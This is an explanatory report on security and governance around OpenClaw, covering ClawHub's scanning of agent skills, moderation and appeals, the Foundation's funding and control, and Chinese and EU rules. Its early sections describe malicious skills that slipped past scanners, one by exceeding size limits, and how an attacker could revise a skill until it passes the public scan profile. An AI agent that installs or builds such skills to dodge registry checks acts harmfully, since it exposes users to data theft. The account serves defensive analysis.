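Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two delivered programs that steal data from Macs. Another exceeded the scanners' size limits. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. To stop oversized files from escaping detection, a registry can refuse any file that its scanners can't read in full.

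According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a ClawHub audit combined three parts by late November: the scanners SkillSpector and A.I.G, the latter from the Chinese technology company Tencent, and ClawHub's own system, ClawScan. ClawScan uses the scanners' findings and the skill's instructions, files and requested permissions to check whether the skill's powers fit its stated purpose. This is the right check for yahoofinance, since a legitimate skill can look dangerous, and a harmless-looking one can request access it has no reason to need.

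| Audit status | What an installer should do |
|---|---|
| Pass | Check the publisher and permissions anyway |
| Review | Read the findings first |
| Warn | Take extra care, because the audit found a serious concern |
| Malicious | Don't install it |
| Pending or Error | Wait for a completed audit |

Despite the advice to wait, OpenClaw can install a skill while its scan is pending or out of date, after showing a warning. Some scans also fail to finish. The documentation describes tests on a single-file skill of 7,877 bytes whose scan had timed out in the live system.

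The scanners have known gaps too. A.I.G can't inspect Python bytecode, a compiled form of the code, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain it until Tencent releases a fix. ClawHub refuses oversized files on the same principle.

Publishers can use ClawScan to run the same checks before uploading a skill to ClawHub. Its page on pkg.go.dev, a directory of Go software, describes a profile that matches ClawHub's live scanners. Honest authors can use it to avoid false alarms, but an attacker can also keep changing a malicious skill until it passes. ClawHub therefore still needs human reports and later rescans.

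### False alarms and appeals

In the month before Steinberger's account of the spring reports, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues. About 460 of them, roughly two thirds, were rescan requests from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. This share isn't the scanner's error rate, because authors of correctly flagged skills had less reason to appeal.

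According to OpenClaw, publishers could previously use a command to request a rescan and, in some cases, appeal through ClawHub. Under the current process, described in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the publisher of a blocked skill downloads the stored scan results, fixes the problem and uploads the skill under a new version number. Moderators can lift a hold if they confirm a false alarm, and a publisher who has lost access to their account can use an appeal form.

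ClawHub can also ban publishers automatically. It checks accounts every day for signs of abuse and warns a publisher who crosses a threshold. If the account is still over the threshold at the first eligible scan after the warning's deadline, the system may ban the publisher without a person's decision. This limits how long a malicious publisher can keep uploading. Honest publishers need appeals promptly reviewed by a person, since the same mistaken signal could cause both the warning and the ban.

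ClawHub doesn't repair other people's plugins, so anyone who finds an accidental vulnerability in one has to tell its author. If the author has disappeared, the plugin may stay in use unrepaired. ClawHub should let another developer take over an abandoned plugin, but only under a new name or after existing users agree. Otherwise, an attacker could take over a trusted plugin and send malicious code to its users as an update.

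Unlike with flaws in the gateway, OpenClaw doesn't disclose flaws in the ClawHub registry by default, because it can repair the hosted service without any action from users. It does disclose a flaw if there is evidence that it affected users, or if users need to replace a credential or update something. This is sensible for a harmless website bug, but users have to trust the registry's operator to recognize real harm.

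### Who controls the OpenClaw Foundation

The OpenClaw Foundation is a 501(c)(3), an American non-profit exempt from federal income tax. It had ten full-time staff when OpenClaw introduced it, six of them engineers. The Foundation sells nothing and relies on donations. Its named major donors are Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company, OpenAI and the University of Michigan, which gives the most.

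David Morin, founder of the investment firm Offline Ventures, was the first board member from outside the project. The announcement doesn't list the full board or the size of any donation. It describes Steinberger as still "making the calls, especially the technical ones", although he now works for OpenAI.

The Foundation signs and publishes the releases. Steinberger used to make them alone, but by spring he shared the work with a Foundation employee. Signing lets operators confirm that a package came from the Foundation, but it doesn't prevent someone with release access from publishing bad code. The Foundation should therefore require two people, preferably with different employers, to approve every release.

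Companies support the project in several ways:

| Organization | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Donations, use of its models, the Codex Security scanner, and an internal team that Steinberger leads |
| NVIDIA | Engineers, and the OpenShell sandbox and NemoClaw, a package that installs OpenClaw with it |
| Tencent | Full-time maintainers for security and ClawHub, and a direct link between security teams |
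| Red Hat | A dedicated team that includes a core maintainer |
| Microsoft | Code contributions and work on Windows support |
| Blacksmith | Computers for running tests |

The case for accepting this help is strong. Volunteers can't reasonably spend six hours a day reading vulnerability reports, and a poorly funded project may leave known flaws open. The companies also run OpenClaw in demanding settings, where they may find problems that a home user never would. Microsoft builds its Scout agents on OpenClaw, so it benefits from fixes that also protect people who use the software for free.

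The project may come to depend on companies whose interests differ from those of its users. OpenAI is the clearest case because it employs the person who has the final say on technical decisions, donates money, provides models and supplies a security tool. If it withdrew, the Foundation could lose all of these at once. OpenAI could also influence the project without giving orders, since maintainers might hesitate to reject a change that their employer or largest supporters wanted.

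OpenClaw argues that its funding model is still better than that of Nous Research, which has venture investors and sells Hermes subscriptions for $20 to $200 a month. It says the Foundation only has to remain useful enough for people to keep donating. This argument doesn't consider who the donors are. A company that donates may want OpenClaw to work well with its own products, just as an investor wants a return.

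OpenClaw has some protection against donor influence. Its MIT license lets anyone copy the code and continue the project elsewhere, and more than 30 organizations support it. But a copy wouldn't automatically receive the name, the release signature or ClawHub, so leaving would be difficult. There is no evidence that a donor has suppressed a vulnerability report or forced a technical decision.

The Foundation could reduce the concern by publishing the names of its board members, each donor's share of its income, and a rule that nobody handles a report about their own employer's product. It should also publish who receives early notice of flaws. Tencent's direct link could speed up fixes, but anyone who learns of a flaw before the fix is public gains an advantage over ordinary operators.

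### China's restrictions and European law

In March 2026, Chinese authorities moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw by government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, including on office computers. They cited the danger of leaked or deleted data, as well as high energy use. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centers announced plans to build an industry around the software. The restrictions limited where people could use OpenClaw but did not stop Chinese companies from developing it.

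The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, regulates organizations that supply software and connected devices on the EU market. It distinguishes manufacturers, which supply products commercially, from open-source software stewards, which are organizations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer.

Article 14 has imposed reporting duties on manufacturers since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

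Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess their products' risks and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Annex I also calls for a secure default configuration, so a company that sells a product based on OpenClaw may need to change settings that OpenClaw's trust model describes as intentional. Under Article 13, if the company finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written.

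Stewards have lighter duties under Article 24. They must document a security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities, and they must cooperate with the authorities. To the extent that stewards take part in development, they must also report flaws that attackers are using. Read literally, the Act starts these duties in December 2027, because Article 24 is not among the parts that apply earlier. Article 64 exempts stewards from the Act's administrative fines.

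| Who | Likely position under the Act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw Foundation | Steward | It is a non-profit that supports software on which companies build products |
| Nous Research | Possibly a manufacturer | Hermes Agent is free, but its setup can connect users to the company's paid service |
| NanoClaw's publisher | Depends on how it earns money | Free software that nobody monetizes is generally outside the manufacturer's duties |
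| A company selling a gateway in the EU | Manufacturer | It supplies the product commercially |
| Someone running a gateway at home | No duties as a manufacturer or steward | They use the software and don't supply it |

These classifications are inferences from the Act's text, and no authority has ruled on the three projects. The classification of Nous Research is the least certain, because the Act's introduction lists as an example of commercial activity a software platform through which a company earns money from other services. That could describe Hermes Agent and its subscription.

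The written reporting policy and incident plan already cover much of what Article 24 requires of the Foundation. It would still need a way to learn quickly that attackers are exploiting a flaw. OpenClaw's gateways run on other people's machines, so the Foundation will usually depend on an operator to notice an attack and report it.
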